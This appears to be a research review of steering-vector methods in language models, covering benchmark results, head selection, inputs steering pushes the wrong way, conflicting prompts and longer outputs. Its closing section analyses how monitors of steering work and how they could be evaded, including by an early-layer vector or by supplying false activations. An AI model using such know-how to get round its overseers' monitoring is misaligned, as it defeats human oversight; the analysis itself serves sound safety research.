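*Steering off Course*, by Da Silva and colleagues, tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For function vectors and Hendel and colleagues' task vectors, it used 11 tasks and compared the results with each model's accuracy after five demonstrations. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that passed each level:

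| Method | 50% of accuracy with demonstrations | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The search covered eight strengths, eight attention-head counts and every layer, which makes 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model. The best setting appears to have been chosen on the same 50 test words, so the figures after the search are probably optimistic. Even so, function vectors failed to recover 90% of the accuracy in almost half the combinations.

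By the same measure, Nadaf's vectors did better. Excluding sentiment flip, their average steered accuracy exceeded 90% of the accuracy with demonstrations in 50 of 66 combinations (76%). This doesn't show that mean-difference vectors are more reliable, because Nadaf names the task in the prompts and accepts an answer anywhere in a short output, whereas *Steering off Course* counts only the model's most probable next token.

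The best settings also varied widely between models and tasks. On Mistral-7B-v0.3, which Nadaf also used, the vector for capitals had no effect until it combined the outputs of 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. An experimenter who used only ten heads, which is enough in GPT-J, would have concluded that this model can't be steered towards capitals.

### Which tasks suit function vectors

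*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which come from broad differences between activations on contrasting examples instead of from selected heads. On Llama 2-Chat 7B, function vectors were better at all four tasks with precise answers: antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalising a word. In-context vectors were better at removing toxic language from sentences and at continuing negative sentences in a positive tone, a task on which function vectors pushed the model away from the desired behaviour.

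The difference may come from how many heads a task depends on. Function vectors worked well when the 20 most influential heads had a large combined effect on the task, as they did for capitals, and badly when that effect was small, as it was for detoxification. If no small group of heads produces most of a behaviour, a vector built from a few heads will miss most of it.

Part of the difference could also come from unequal tuning. Brumley and colleagues tried several strengths and numbers of demonstrations for the in-context vectors and kept the best, but left the strength of the function vectors fixed. *Steering off Course* later found that changing this strength helped many models. Moving the function vectors from a layer a third of the way through the model to one in the middle also improved the average result on the behavioural tasks by about 10%.

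How researchers spread a vector over several layers also seems to matter. Brumley and colleagues added the whole function vector at two or more layers, which worsened performance on precise tasks and, beyond two layers, made the text much more repetitive. Pham and colleagues instead added each head's average output at that head's own position, and accuracy rose on all three models, by up to 0.156. The results are compatible, because adding the whole vector repeatedly multiplies the total amount added, while distributing its parts adds each part only once.

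### Inputs that steering pushes the wrong way

Steering can backfire on some inputs even when it works on average. Tan and colleagues studied this with mean-difference vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as corrigibility, on Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 chat models. For each question, they subtracted the score of the other answer from the score of the answer showing the trait. They varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and took the slope of this difference as the question's steerability. A negative slope means the vector makes the trait less likely.

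On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions. Part of the variation came from details unrelated to the trait, such as whether the answer showing it was labelled A or B. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when making the vectors, so balancing the data doesn't remove this bias.

Nadaf reports that steering lowers average accuracy in at most 1% of cases and acknowledges that this doesn't rule out harm to individual inputs. Accuracy is a poor way to find such harm when the unsteered model is nearly always wrong, because there are few correct answers for steering to make wrong. A better measure is how much steering changes the correct answer's score relative to the strongest wrong answer on each input, reported as a distribution over inputs. The two margins in the antonym test are a simple version of this measure.

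There is no established way to know in advance which tasks will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) presents predicting a behaviour's steerability from its description as a long-term aspiration.

### Demonstrations and written instructions

A prompt can also specify a task by naming it, as in "Find the antonym". According to Pham and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues found in 2025 that demonstrations and written instructions mostly engage different attention heads, though one might expect the two to yield similar vectors if function vectors contain something like an instruction.

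Different heads can write similar information into the residual stream. Pham and colleagues made vectors from written instructions on two Llama models and one Qwen model, and selected the heads in two ways. The first used the causal measure that Todd and colleagues introduced. The second traced the model's answer back to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city", and kept the heads that carried most of those words' influence on the answer. The two methods chose mostly different heads for the same instructions.

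When the researchers used one set of heads for all tasks, the tracing method gave higher accuracy than the causal measure on every model, by up to 0.194. Only the tracing method's vectors worked reasonably well for translation and capitalisation. When the researchers chose heads separately for each task, the two methods did about equally well. Different heads can therefore support the same task, so finding different heads for demonstrations and instructions doesn't prove that the model represents the task in two ways.

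Comparing the directions of the vectors wouldn't settle the question either, because vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect. Nadaf cites a 2024 report of more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code. How closely two prompts' vectors match also depends on which attention heads researchers include. Opielka and colleagues found "concept vectors", which, like function vectors, consist of head outputs but are more stable across question formats.

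Researchers could make one antonym vector from demonstrations and another from instructions, then add each to the model's activations as it processes the same unseen words. If both vectors succeed on most words and fail on the same ones, they probably trigger similar processing. If their errors differ, the two prompts may produce the same answers through different processing. Similar overall accuracy wouldn't be enough evidence of similar processing, because two vectors could each get 80% right while failing on different words.

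### Prompts that ask for something else

A neutral prompt such as "hot →" doesn't specify a task. A conflicting prompt specifies one task while the vector steers the model toward another, which shows how strong the vector's instruction is. For example, with Todd and colleagues' antonym vector, the model often produced antonyms even when the prompt specified synonyms.

A test that adds a function vector for one task to a prompt requesting another should count how often the model performs the vector's task, the prompt's task or neither. For example, if adding an antonym vector to a prompt that asks for synonyms cuts synonyms from 80% to 20% of answers but raises antonyms only from 2% to 5%, the vector has mostly disrupted the model. A vector that fails to override a clear written request may still control the task on neutral prompts, so this failure shows only that its control is limited.

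Tan and colleagues created such conflicts in their multiple-choice questions. They added system or user messages that encouraged or discouraged a trait, sometimes with the two opposing each other. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback for control, because people usually steer a model towards behavior it wouldn't otherwise show.

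Brumley and colleagues tested another form of conflict by placing three demonstrations with shuffled answers before the query. They also embedded the query in ordinary sentences, where function vectors still improved considerably on the unsteered model, though accuracy was generally lower than on prompts like those used to produce the vectors. In-context vectors lost most or all of their effect on some tasks.

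### Longer outputs

Most of this evidence concerns answers of a few tokens. For longer outputs, researchers can add the vector only at the end of the prompt or again at every new token. The two procedures need separate tests because a vector added once can still influence later tokens through attention, while one added throughout may keep steering the model toward the task after it is complete.

Pham and colleagues show one longer example, in which the model continues "I love Yellowstone National Park" for 20 tokens with vectors for English-to-Spanish translation. With the standard vector, the model replied in English. With their improved vector, it began with "Me too!" and then switched to Spanish, asking whether the reader likes Yellowstone and starting another question about a national park. The improved vector changed the language, but the model didn't translate the sentence, so by the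 definition above this example shows a push towards Spanish and not control of the translation task.

A test of translation should therefore check the text's language, meaning and fluency. Brumley and colleagues measured fluency by the variety of two- and three-word sequences, which falls when a model repeats itself. They found that the best vectors of either kind usually affected fluency only slightly.

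Instructions about format or length are easier to test because a program can check whether the model followed them on any subject, for example by counting words or checking that a table is valid. The logit lens is much less useful for these instructions, since no particular next word is the correct answer to "use fewer than 50 words". A length instruction might slightly change hundreds of word choices, which top-10 accuracy would miss, or it might mainly affect when the model ends its answer.

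### Behavioural tests and monitoring

Nadaf advises practitioners to check a vector's accuracy before using it, because geometric similarity and vocabulary projections are weak evidence of whether it works. That advice is sound, but Nadaf's conclusion that "only behavioral evaluation is reliable" is too strong. Behavioural tests are reliable only for the inputs and outcomes they cover, and Tan and colleagues' results show how much an average can miss. Such tests also don't identify the mechanism unless they include comparisons that distinguish the possible ones. The antonym test is mostly behavioural, since it compares outputs and token scores. Internal measurements are still useful for finding out what outputs can't show, such as which layers produce the effect, provided researchers know how often those measurements fail.

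A blank logit lens reading shows only that the unembedding doesn't give a high score to the tokens researchers looked for, at that position and layer in that run. The information may be present in another form, or the model may not compute it until a later layer. A blank reading also doesn't rule out that someone has steered the model.

This supports Nadaf's warning that monitoring based on vocabulary projections may miss steering, but Nadaf didn't test a monitor. Such a test would count missed cases and false alarms across a mixture of steered and unsteered runs. The study instead checked whether the lens found a known correct answer, which a real monitor usually wouldn't have in advance. A monitor could look for any unusual change in the lens's output, and steering changed that output greatly on several Mistral tasks. The study's tasks were harmless ones such as plurals and capitals, so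 detection rates for dangerous behaviour remain unknown.

At the last layer, the logit lens adds nothing to what a monitor can read in the output. Earlier layers help only if they give a warning sooner or reveal something the output conceals. An early-layer function vector could keep a lens-based monitor from gaining either benefit, even if the vector's effect on the final text is obvious.

A monitor with a trusted copy of the model has a more direct option. It can run the same prompt without intervention and subtract the activations. At the first layer where someone has added a vector, the difference is

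$$h'_\ell - h_\ell = \alpha v$$

apart from small rounding errors. This would reveal the vector whether or not it decodes to recognisable words. The method requires an extra forward pass and genuine activations from the deployed model, so someone who controls the computer running the model could defeat it by supplying false ones.
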